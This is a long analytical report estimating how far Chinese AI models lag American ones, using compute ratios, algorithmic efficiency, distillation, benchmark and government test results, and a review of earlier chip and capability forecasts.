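| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 141 |

DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 and outperformed it with less than a tenth of the training compute. If algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold a year, the compute needed would only have halved in that time. But Llama 3.1 is a dense model and took an unusually large amount of compute to train, so the comparison exaggerates how fast the whole field was improving.

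DeepSeek-V3 is a sparse mixture-of-experts model that uses only 5.5% of its weights for each token. A dense model with the same number of weights would need 18 times as many operations. But a dense model could match DeepSeek-V3's performance with far fewer weights, so the real saving is smaller. Gundlach and colleagues assume a twofold saving, based on earlier studies.

**Low precision.** DeepSeek did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit. Nvidia's chips process 8-bit numbers twice as fast, and each takes half as much memory. This saves chip time without reducing the number of operations, so estimates of A based on operation counts don't include the saving.

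DeepSeek has made attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones, more efficient. This step uses intermediate results that the model stores for each conversation. DeepSeek-V2 compressed these results and needed 93% less memory for them than the company's previous model. Memory savings are especially valuable to developers who use Huawei's chips. DeepSeek-V3.2 quickly scans the earlier tokens and gives full attention to only 2,048 of them, or 1.6% of a 128,000-token text.

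DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.79 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 per GPU-hour. According to the company's technical report, this excludes earlier research and experiments. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in chips. The $5.6 million is therefore a fair measure of the cost of repeating the run with finished methods, but not of the cost of developing the model.

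The same is true of R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek made from V3 with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek put the additional cost at $294,000, about 5% of V3's. Epoch AI scores R1 almost 7 points higher than V3. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so DeepSeek gained about half a year's progress for very little extra compute. OpenAI had already shown that reasoning models worked, so DeepSeek had less searching to do.

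Moonshot's models have grown despite its compute savings. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, nearly three times as many as Kimi K2. Size alone isn't enough to determine K3's training compute, which also depends on the number of training tokens and how many weights the model uses for each one.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. In the original version, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which usually requires direct access to the teacher. A developer that can only use a rival's public service can still train the student on the teacher's written answers. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) points out that the developer can also ask the teacher to judge the student's answers.

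This saves compute because the teacher's developer has already done the trial and error that produced good answers. DeepSeek tested this by training a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples, most of them made with R1. The student solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek used large-scale reinforcement learning on the same Qwen model instead, the model solved 47%.

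Distillation also makes a developer's methods look more efficient than they are, because the student's C leaves out the compute that went into the teacher. Ho and colleagues dropped distilled models from their estimate of A for this reason. A forecaster who includes them may overestimate how well a Chinese developer would perform without an American teacher.

It is less clear how much Chinese companies have distilled from American models. Anthropic has said several times that it traced such attempts to Chinese laboratories. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's export-controlled GB300 chips, which would be a different explanation for its progress. Scaling01 thinks that distillation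 has helped Chinese developers somewhat, but that no outsider knows how much.

Kimi K3's ECI score of 157 is only 5 points below Claude Fable 5's, but the British and American government institutes that test AI models found a much larger gap in hacking skills. On a test with 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code, Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76%. The American models gained full control in 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

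The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain this pattern. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced hacking, so answers collected from Claude would contain few examples of it. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for the test, which revealed abilities that ordinary users can't easily see or copy.

However, Kimi K3 is also weak in mathematics, where Anthropic has no such reason to block requests. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older. Moonshot may have concentrated on the skills that popular benchmarks measure. Of the 35 benchmarks it published results for, 20 tested coding or work as an agent and none tested hacking. Scaling01 notes that developers can improve the skills these benchmarks test with their own reinforcement learning, and that catching up is easier when others have shown what is possible.

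With or without distillation, a model learns best what its training examples cover. A developer that wants high scores will collect examples similar to the benchmark questions, but it is harder to collect enough examples of rare problems or of recovering from mistakes in a long task. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest American model succeeded six or seven times. Benchmarks with short questions can miss this difference in reliability.

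American companies can make distillation harder by closing suspicious accounts, limiting the number of requests or hiding the model's reasoning. Delaying a model's release would work better, because outsiders can't collect answers from a model they can't use. In July 2026, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were already holding back their strongest models, but because of legal uncertainty about dangerous capabilities rather than to prevent distillation. Delays and account bans can't remove answers that Chinese companies have already collected, and those companies can send new requests through accounts that look unrelated.

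If the restrictions worked, Chinese developers would have to generate more of their training examples themselves. This takes high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so losing access to American teacher models would make China's HBM shortage a bigger problem.

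## From a compute gap to a capability lag in months

A ratio of effective compute measures the gap between two countries. How long the follower needs to cover that gap also depends on how fast effective compute grows.

### The lag formula

Suppose that the leader's effective compute E grows exponentially:

ln E(t) = ln E(0) + (g_C + g_A) × t

Here t is in years, and g_C and g_A are the natural logarithms of the factors by which compute and algorithmic efficiency grow each year. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, for example, g_C = ln 4.5 = 1.50.

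The follower has 1/R of the leader's compute and the same methods, so its ln E is lower by ln R. The leader's ln E rises by g_C + g_A every year. The leader therefore passed the follower's present level L years ago, where:

L = ln R ÷ (g_C + g_A)

If each new method also reaches the follower d years late, the follower's ln E is lower by a further g_A × d, and the lag becomes:

L = (ln R + g_A × d) ÷ (g_C + g_A)

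If R = 10, compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency grows sixfold a year, the lag is 8.4 months. It rises to 10.6 months if efficiency grows only threefold.

The growth rates in the previous section give similar results. Gundlach and colleagues cite 4.1-fold yearly growth in the compute used for notable training runs. Combining this with the sixfold efficiency growth that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 gives a lag of 8.6 months for R = 10. Their older estimate of 2.7-fold growth gives 11.5 months. The full range of the newer estimate, from no growth to 50-fold growth, gives lags from 20 months down to 5.

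At the 4.1-fold and sixfold rates, each month of delay in receiving methods adds 0.56 months to the lag. A follower that gets every method six months late is 3.4 months further behind than its compute alone would imply.

The growth rate for compute may be out of date. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 2023, and Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶, which implies growth of at most about 1.6-fold a year. If efficiency had still grown sixfold a year, a tenfold gap in compute would mean a lag of 12 months. But capability kept rising steadily, so efficiency probably grew faster than that and offset some of the slowdown in compute.

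A forecaster can avoid the problem, because the formula needs only the sum of the two rates. The frontier on Epoch AI's capabilities index, the ECI, rises by 14 points a year, and the scores of Meta's Llama models show how many points extra compute is worth when the methods stay the same:

- Llama 2 70B took ten times as much compute as Llama 2 7B and scores 15.2 points higher. At 14 points a year, that is 13 months of progress.
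- Llama 3.1 405B took about 50 times as much as Llama 3.1 8B and scores 13.6 points higher, or 8 points for each tenfold increase. That is 7 months of progress.

These older models had no reasoning training, so they are an imperfect guide to today's models. Still, the resulting lag of 7 to 13 months for a tenfold compute ratio agrees with the calculation from growth rates.

### Why the lag barely responds to compute

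The lag depends on the logarithm of R, while the number of AI systems a country can run depends on R itself. The table uses compute growth of 4.1-fold a year and assumes that both countries' systems need the same amount of compute.

| Compute ratio R | Lag if efficiency grows sixfold a year | Lag if it grows 2.7-fold | Follower's AI systems for every 100 of the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 months | 3.5 months | 50 |
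| 5 | 6.0 months | 8.0 months | 20 |
| 10 | 8.6 months | 11.5 months | 10 |
| 20 | 11.2 months | 15.0 months | 5 |
| 100 | 17.3 months | 23.0 months | 1 |

Doubling R adds about three months to the lag, whatever R was before, and halves the number of AI systems the follower can run relative to the leader. Halving R has the opposite effects.

This limits the error that a missed workaround causes in a forecast of the lag. For example, Huawei's chip without high-bandwidth memory cuts Nvidia's lead in 2026 output from 46-fold to 26-fold. If those ratios applied to whole countries, a forecaster who missed the chip would overestimate the lag by only about two months but underestimate the number of AI systems China can run by more than 40%.

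A short lag is weak evidence about the size of the compute gap. At the faster efficiency rate, a lag of five months implies that the leader has 3.8 times the follower's compute, and a lag of eight months implies 8.5 times. Measured lags for the same model often differ by three months, so they can't give a useful estimate of the compute ratio R.

The last column of the table changes if one country's models need less compute for the same work, and the evidence on that is mixed. scaling01 judges that Moonshot's Kimi K3 reasons less efficiently than American models. But CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar capability, on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI compared the prices that developers charge, which may not reflect the compute they use.

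A lag in months can also change even if the compute ratio stays the same. If progress became twice as fast in both countries, a lag of 8.6 months would shrink to 4.3, although the follower's models would be just as far behind in capability. A slowdown at the frontier would lengthen the lag in the same way.

### Looking back and looking forward

scaling01 distinguishes two kinds of lag. The backward-looking lag is the time since the leader had the capability that the follower has now. The forward-looking lag is the time until the follower reaches the leader's present capability. In terms of effective compute:

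Backward-looking lag = ln(E of leader ÷ E of follower) ÷ leader's past growth rate

Forward-looking lag = ln(E of leader ÷ E of follower) ÷ follower's future growth rate

The backward-looking and forward-looking lags are equal only if the follower's effective compute will grow as fast as the leader's did. Suppose R is 10 today, the follower's compute doubles each year, and the leader's grows 4.1-fold. If efficiency grows sixfold a year in both countries, the backward-looking lag is 8.6 months and the forward-looking lag is 11.1 months. A year later, R is about 20 and the backward-looking lag has risen to 11.3 months.

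Chip controls mainly affect the follower's future growth, so they should change the forward-looking lag first. A backward-looking lag measured today mostly reflects chips that developers bought or rented in earlier years.

### The lag on Epoch AI's index

All the measured US–China lags describe the past unless they include a forecast. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to late 2025, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. Every model that led Epoch's index in that period was American.

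A Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one, so an analyst has to choose which American model to count from. Counting from the last frontier model that the Chinese model beat gives a longer lag than counting from the first one it failed to match. The table applies both methods to Chinese models that set a new national high, using Epoch AI's scores as of September 2026.

| Chinese model | Last frontier model it beat | First it failed to match | Lag in months |
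|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | o1-mini | o1 | 1.1–4.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking (July 2025) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | 3.3–3.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | 6.7–7.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | o3-pro | GPT-5 | 5.7–7.6 |
| GLM-5.1 (April 2026) | GPT-5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 4.6–6.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max (May 2026) | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 Pro | 5.2–6.0 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | GPT-5.3 Codex | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4–5.3 |

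The lag has fallen somewhat since late 2025, but it was even shorter when DeepSeek released R1. Errors in the scores are large compared with the changes in the table. Kimi K3's score is 157.3, with a 90% interval from 154.7 to 159.7. On Epoch AI's trend line for the frontier, the lower end of that interval corresponds to a lag of 7.3 months and the upper end to 3.1 months.

The table shows lags on the day of release, when they are shortest. Until a better Chinese model comes out, the lag grows by a month every month. The day before Moonshot released Kimi K3, the best Chinese model was Qwen3.7-Max, whose lag had grown to between 7 and 8 months. It fell to about 5 overnight. If a country releases its best models at regular intervals and each is equally far behind on release, then:

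Average lag = lag on release + half the interval between releases

This is one reason why an average over several years can be longer than the lag that analysts quote after an impressive launch.

scaling01 estimated Kimi K3's lag by fitting a trend line to each country's best models, which smooths out the effect of release dates. The result was 6.1 months, based on a preliminary score that was almost two points lower than Epoch AI's later one. *On Kimi K3*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that the preliminary score lay exactly on the Chinese trend line. By that measure Kimi K3 continued China's earlier rate of progress and didn't break from it.

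To estimate the forward-looking lag, scaling01 asked when a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release to the public. Anthropic had published a score only on its own version of the index, and scaling01 converted that score to an ECI of about 161.

| Trend line | Predicted date for a score of 161 | Forward-looking lag | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
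| Moonshot | 23 December 2026 | 8.6 months | 7.1–10.6 months |
| Z.ai | 31 December 2026 | 8.8 months | 6.6–12.5 months |
| Best Chinese models | 7 March 2027 | 11 months | 8.7–14.4 months |

These lags are longer than the backward-looking one mainly because Mythos Preview was well above the trend when it appeared. They assume that each developer keeps improving at its past rate. The single-company lines may also overstate future improvement, since scaling01 was looking at the fastest-growing Chinese developers and part of their speed may have been luck.

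Epoch AI tracks a related gap between models whose weights anyone can download and closed models. Chinese companies make many of the best open models, but Epoch AI isn't comparing countries here. It puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, or 8 ECI points. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take almost seven months, so even averages from a single source can suggest quite different gaps.

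### Government tests and developers' own benchmarks

When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it found the model level with GPT-5, a lag of about eight months. DeepSeek's own results showed it to be about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

CAISI's statistical method is close to the one behind Epoch AI's index, but CAISI fits it to individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. It gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose its tests before it had any results and ran them with fixed limits on how much text models could generate. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it had set up the model correctly.

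| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025, school mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software engineering | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench, rewriting programs in another language (private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract reasoning (semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking | 32% | 46% | 71% |

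DeepSeek's model is close to Opus 4.6 on the familiar public tests but 16 or 17 points behind on the two that outsiders can't practise on. This could mean DeepSeek trained on material similar to the public questions. But the model also did badly on the hacking test, which is public, so the secrecy of the other two tests doesn't fully explain its weak results. DeepSeek had reported no results for the hacking test, and developers tend to work on the skills they plan to advertise.

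Across all the tests, CAISI rated Opus 4.6 about 200 points above V4 Pro, which means Opus 4.6 had about three times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks had made the two look equal.

Epoch AI's scores are consistent with CAISI's assessment of V4 Pro. They put the model between o3-pro and GPT-5, which gives a lag of 8.5 to 10.4 months. But Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot had released four days earlier, scored higher, and its score implies a lag of only 5.0 to 6.4 months. An eight-month lag for V4 Pro therefore doesn't mean that China as a whole was eight months behind.

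CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 after its release in June. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's overall capabilities level with those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking skills level with those of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Z.ai had placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests, which would be a lag of at most two months. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, well below Opus 4.6.

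Small changes in scores, or in the set of tests, can move a lag by months. The lag fell from eight months to six even though GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about two percentage points of each other on seven of the eight tests that both took, and V4 Pro was ahead on two of those seven. GLM-5.2's main advantage was in hacking, where it scored 39% to V4 Pro's 32%. CAISI had also left out abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weak areas.

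### Why Kimi K3 looked level with American models

Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind, until Kimi K3 appeared. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argues in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks* that China has caught up at the frontier.

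Some benchmarks support this. Kimi K3 beat the week-old GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 results that Moonshot published. It also ranked third on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. scaling01 uses that index to calculate a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months, or 2.9 months from trend lines, which cross in late 2027.

Coding and agentic tasks, where Kimi K3 is strong, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. The index also doesn't adjust for how hard each test is. Scaling01 therefore treats it as a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers the ECI for general capability. A company choosing a coding assistant may reasonably prefer the Artificial Analysis index.

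The Decoder reports that the lag depends on the task. Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to lead a ranking of front-end coding (building web pages). But on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, it solved about 39% of the problems, while some American models solved close to 90%.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test of hacking skills, also found a large gap. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

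The institutes gave no lag in months, but their results allow a rough estimate for Kimi K3. Its lag was probably shorter than 5.3 months, the age of Opus 4.6, because GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6 and Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2. The lag was probably longer than 2.8 months, the age of GPT-5.5, because Kimi K3 scored 32% on the test of attacks on Chrome's code, where CAISI had given GPT-5.5 about 41%.

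The lag in hacking is three to five months, no longer than the lag in general capability, even though the difference in scores is much larger. This is because American models had improved at hacking very quickly. On CAISI's Chrome test, GLM-5.2, which matched Opus 4.6 from February, scored 21%, while Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, scored 57%. When the best models improve that fast, models a few months behind are much weaker in practice.

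### Gaps in percent

Other reports give the gap as a percentage, which usually sounds smaller. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that the Stanford AI Index put the gap at 2.7% in March 2026 and called it "effectively closed". ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. By October, Bloomberg Intelligence's figure was about 3%.

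A percentage gap can't be converted into months without knowing the scale and how fast the best score rises. On the ECI, Kimi K3 is 3.2% below Claude Fable 5, the best model in Epoch AI's September data. That gap is 5 points, which the best score takes more than four months to gain. The percentage is arbitrary because Epoch AI could have started the scale anywhere. If it had subtracted 100 points from every score, the same gap would be 8%.

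Ratings based on human preferences have a similar problem. In the front-end coding ranking, Kimi K3 has 1,679 points and Fable 5 has 1,631, a lead of 2.9%. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 48-point lead means people prefer Kimi K3's work in 57% of direct comparisons.

Tests with a maximum score of 100% distort the comparison differently, because the gap in scores has to shrink as both countries' models approach the maximum. On the three mathematics tests that CAISI used, DeepSeek V4 Pro is within 4 points of GPT-5.5. If a forecaster averaged scores on such tests over several years, China would appear to be catching up even if the lag in months never changed.

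### Models that the public can't use

Analysts usually measure the lag from public release dates, because they rarely know when a company finished a model. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Chinese developers also finish models before releasing them, so only the difference between the two countries' delays affects the lag. Scaling01 thinks American companies test their models for safety much more thoroughly than Chinese companies do, which might add a month.

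A company can also keep its strongest model to itself for longer. Kimi K3's backward-looking lag depends on when an American company first reached Kimi K3's level, so counting unreleased models wouldn't have changed it if they all scored higher than Kimi K3, as Mythos Preview did. Unreleased models have a larger effect on the forward-looking lag, because they raise the target the follower has to reach.

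### Estimates from October to December 2026

Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI research institute at Tsinghua University, put the gap at 2 to 3 months in October, according to China Daily. Researchers at DeepSeek estimated internally that same month that they were 3 to 6 months behind, and that this could grow to 9 months if they completely lost the ability to distil American models, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

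The lag formula can be used to convert those researchers' estimate of distillation's benefit into compute. At the 4.1-fold and sixfold growth rates, an extra 3 to 6 months of lag is equivalent to dividing a developer's compute by 2.2 to 5. Losing all rented compute abroad would cut ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total by 36%, which would add only 1.7 months to the lag.

Individual companies may lose much more time than the national average. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major models to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all access to foreign data centres. If each new model were as far behind on release as before, doubling the interval would add three months to Moonshot's average lag. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi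 K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3, and says that Kimi K4 might not arrive until mid-2027.

Z.ai has missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation. The new rule on foreign data centres could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. scaling01's December dates for Moonshot and Z.ai therefore look too early, unless one of their smaller models reaches 161 first.

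Epoch AI's trend line for the frontier, extended to 3 December 2026, reaches about 169, with a 90% interval from 165 to 175. Kimi K3 would then be nearly ten months behind the trend. Chinese companies have released other models since Kimi K3, including DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in September and Z.ai's GLM-5.4 in late November, so China's lag is shorter if either scores higher than Kimi K3.

### Does the formula fit the data?

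The AI Futures Project's fivefold ratio and Heim's tenfold ratio give lags of 6.0 and 8.6 months with sixfold efficiency growth. The measured average of seven months falls between them. But both ratios compare the two countries' total chips, whereas a model's capability depends on the compute that went into developing it. The ratio between two training runs can be very different:

Ratio between runs = ratio of total compute × (leader's share used in its run ÷ follower's share)

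If the leader has ten times as much compute but uses 2% of it for its best model while the follower uses 10%, the leader's run is only twice as large as the follower's, and the formula gives a lag of 2.6 months.

Epoch AI's estimates of training compute produce a wide range of ratios for 2025:

| Training runs compared | Compute ratio | Lag from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max | 4.4 | 5.6 months |
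| GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 16 | 10.3 months |
| Grok 4 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 119 | 17.9 months |

Epoch AI labels its figures for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max as speculative. Even so, the ratio varies so much with the choice of models that a forecaster could find a ratio to fit almost any lag.

Grok 4 also shows a weakness in the formula, because compute sets a general trend but is a poor guide to how two particular models will compare. By these estimates, xAI used almost eight times as much compute for Grok 4 as OpenAI did for GPT-5 a month later, yet GPT-5 scores higher. Four months after Grok 4's release, Kimi K2 Thinking came within a point of its score with less than 1% of its compute. If methods become six times as efficient each year, four months would make them only 1.8 times as efficient. The remaining factor of about 66 has to come from better methods at Moonshot, distillation,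 waste at xAI or errors in the estimates.

Quite different situations also produce the same seven-month lag:

- The leader has five times the compute, and its methods reach the follower two months late.
- The leader has ten times the compute, but distillation or better methods make the follower about 1.5 times as efficient.
- Both have the same compute, and methods reach the follower a year late.

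A good fit to one average can't show which of these explanations is right, but they predict different effects when China's compute changes. If compute causes most of the lag, halving China's compute relative to America's should add about 2.6 months to it once developers have trained new models. If slow imitation causes most of the lag, chip controls matter less than controls on access to American models.

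The restrictions of late 2026 are a poor test of how compute affects the lag, because Chinese developers are losing rented compute and access to American models at about the same time. If the lag grows in 2027, the national average won't show which loss caused it. Comparing companies would be more informative, since Moonshot reportedly relied heavily on chips abroad and others may have relied more on distilling American models.

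## How earlier forecasts fared and how to build better ones

In 2025 and early 2026, several forecasters made predictions about China's chip output or its lag in AI capability, with specific numbers and dates. Most of those dates have now passed, and the remaining predictions can already be compared with later estimates.

### What forecasters predicted and what happened

In December 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, published one of the more pessimistic assessments of Chinese hardware, McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. McGuire argued that Huawei was falling further behind Nvidia, and calculated that even on very aggressive assumptions about Huawei's production, its computing output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Earlier in 2025, Heim had predicted in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that Chinese models would probably catch up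 with American ones that year, even though the United States had about ten times as much compute.

Two more forecasts came from organisations with inside information. McGuire cites a US Commerce Department estimate from June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China.

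| Forecast | Assumed constraint | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 2025: China 3–6 months behind through 2028 | Total chips, with China pooling most of its own | Chinese models 4–8 months behind on release in 2026 | Close so far, but without the pooling |
| Heim, 2025: Chinese models match American ones that year | Chips limit the number of AI systems, not the best model | About 7 months behind in November 2025 | Miss: the American frontier kept moving |
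| Commerce Department, June 2025: 200,000 Chinese AI chips in 2025 | Chinese factories | About 800,000 Ascends | Miss: Huawei had foreign dies and memory |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025: under a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM | HBM, no longer logic dies | About 1.5 million, half of them without HBM | Right constraint, total too low |
| McGuire, December 2025: Huawei at 4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 2% in 2027 | SMIC's process and capacity | 3.8% in 2026 | Hit for 2026, with errors that cancelled |
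| The Substrate, 2026: legal H200s supply 60% of China's new compute | Memory for domestic chips | Some tens of thousands of H200s on the mainland | Miss: Beijing withheld approval |
| Nvidia, August 2026: no data-centre revenue from China | Export and import rules | $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October | Miss: sales resumed briefly |

The Commerce Department may have meant only chips with Chinese-made dies, in which case its estimate was less wrong than it looks.

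Most of the outcomes are also estimates, chiefly Epoch AI's, and its figure of 1.5 million Ascend chips may be a little high. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reported in May that Huawei expected $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. At the 2025 average revenue per chip, $12 billion corresponds to about 1.3 million chips. TrendForce gives list prices at the start of 2026 of about 60,000 yuan for a 950PR and 90,000 for a 910C. At those prices, the 750,000 950PRs and 430,000 910Cs in Epoch AI's estimate would cost about $12.5 billion, which already exceeds Huawei's expected revenue without counting the more expensive 950DTs. But Huawei may have given large buyers discounts, kept chips for its own cloud service or won more orders since May.

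### Forecasts that were right for the wrong reasons

McGuire's 4% is close to Epoch AI's 3.8%, but only because two errors cancelled. McGuire assumed that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026, half of them 910Cs and half Ascend 950s, providing about 1.3 million H100e. Epoch AI's estimate is a third lower. McGuire also assumed 6.75 million chips for Nvidia, compared with Epoch AI's 5.9 million. In McGuire's middle case, Huawei made 1 million chips and its share was under 3%.

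McGuire blamed SMIC's 7 nm process and limited capacity for Huawei's low output, whereas Epoch AI finds that memory is the binding constraint. This difference didn't affect the 2026 figure but could affect 2027's, because faster progress at the memory maker CXMT would raise Huawei's output even if SMIC didn't improve. McGuire also assumed that Huawei would make only Ascend 950s in 2027. Huawei has since brought forward the Ascend 960, which should be twice as fast, to early that year, and Epoch AI cites reports that Nvidia's densest Rubin Ultra racks have been delayed to 2028. Both changes favour Huawei, but the 2% forecast requires it to make 4 million chips, well over twice Epoch AI's estimate for 2026.

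The AI Futures Project expected China to start pooling its chips in 2026 and nearly finish by 2027, but the leading Chinese models of 2026 still came from separate companies, including Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The group had put DeepSeek's share of the world's compute at barely 1%, and expected the leading American company to hold 15–20%. By the lag formula in the previous section, a 15- to 20-fold gap in compute gives a lag of 10 to 11 months, but the measured lag was about six months. Something other than pooling therefore made Chinese developers three to four times as effective as the compute gap implies. Possible explanations include distillation, rented chips and better methods.

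The Substrate's forecast has the opposite problem, because its total looks good despite what seem to be large errors in its parts. It expected about 480,000 H100e from legal imports and 200,000 from Chinese-made Ascend chips. If five companies each received 10,000 H200s, legal imports came to only 50,000, while Epoch AI expects 880,000 from Huawei. Together that is 930,000 H100e before any smuggled chips, compared with The Substrate's central forecast of 800,000 for all channels and its 90% range of about 375,000 to 1.5 million.

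Heim wrote after DeepSeek released R1, when the lag was unusually short. Heim's claim about total compute has held up better. By ChinaTalk's count, the rest of the world has ten times as much compute as China if rented chips are counted in the country where they are located.

American Affairs published the clearest statement that China is catching up in chipmaking. In November 2024, a contributor wrote that the end of 2025 would be a better time to judge whether China could close its technology gaps. In a 2026 essay, the same writer announced an "era of Chinese ascendancy" in semiconductor manufacturing. Readers can't score this forecast because the writer names no measure. The writer has a much better case if the measure is the share of chipmaking tools that Chinese factories buy domestically than if it is transistor density, where SMIC is still at half of TSMC's level.

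### Five causes of error

Forecasters have underestimated what Chinese factories can make, most clearly when SMIC went past 14 nm. They have also expected volume production too early. Mujtaba reported in *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* that CXMT had postponed its HBM3 to the second half of 2026. Patel and colleagues thought CXMT would probably be able to make the newer HBM3E in 2026, and it had made small quantities by August. In *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, Downing (2026) found no Chinese company making HBM in volume by late November. A first working product is therefore weak evidence about output in the following year.

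Forecasters made a different kind of mistake about chip redesign. Patel and colleagues had ruled out slower memory, but Huawei then designed the 950PR to use it. McGuire noted that the Ascend 950 would be weaker than the 910C and suggested that Huawei might be struggling to make advanced chips. It probably was, but the 950's smaller dies were a way around the problem, because a larger share of smaller dies work.

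Errors about algorithms affect a forecast's lag but not its chip count. Heim expected no lag by the end of 2025, but the actual lag was about seven months. At the growth rates used above, that error is equivalent to overestimating Chinese developers' effective compute by a factor of 6.5. None of the chip errors in the table is nearly that large when spread over China's whole supply.

Forecasters got policy wrong mainly by misjudging Beijing. McGuire thought China's refusal to import Nvidia's H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. Patel and colleagues expected Beijing to relent as soon as Huawei ran out of HBM, or thought it might be bluffing to get a better chip. By November 2026, Huawei was so short of HBM that it asked some customers to find their own. Beijing was also offered a better chip, the H200, but still withheld approval for large-scale imports.

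American and Chinese rules can also conflict. Tom's Hardware reported in May that US regulators required Chinese buyers to use H200s only inside China, while Beijing had told companies to use Nvidia hardware only abroad.

Smuggling and stockpiles are hard to forecast because the people involved hide them. Patel and colleagues believed that smugglers had stopped sending HBM to China attached to useless processors, though they allowed for other routes. Stan describes the same trick still working in late 2026. US rules ban exports of HBM by itself but classify a finished package by its processor. One smuggler designs processors too weak for any data centre, and packaging companies outside China attach Korean memory to them. Couriers take the packages from Hong Kong to the mainland, where workshops heat them and lift the memory off. Many stacks crack or warp, so an analyst who estimates smuggled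 memory from distributors' sales should subtract these losses.

### Whether policy caused larger misses than engineering

The forecasts for 2026 can be roughly compared in H100 equivalents (H100e). The forecast for legal imports comes from The Substrate, and the others come from Patel and colleagues, who expected Huawei's foreign memory to run out around the end of 2025. The later estimates come from Epoch AI, except the one for imports.

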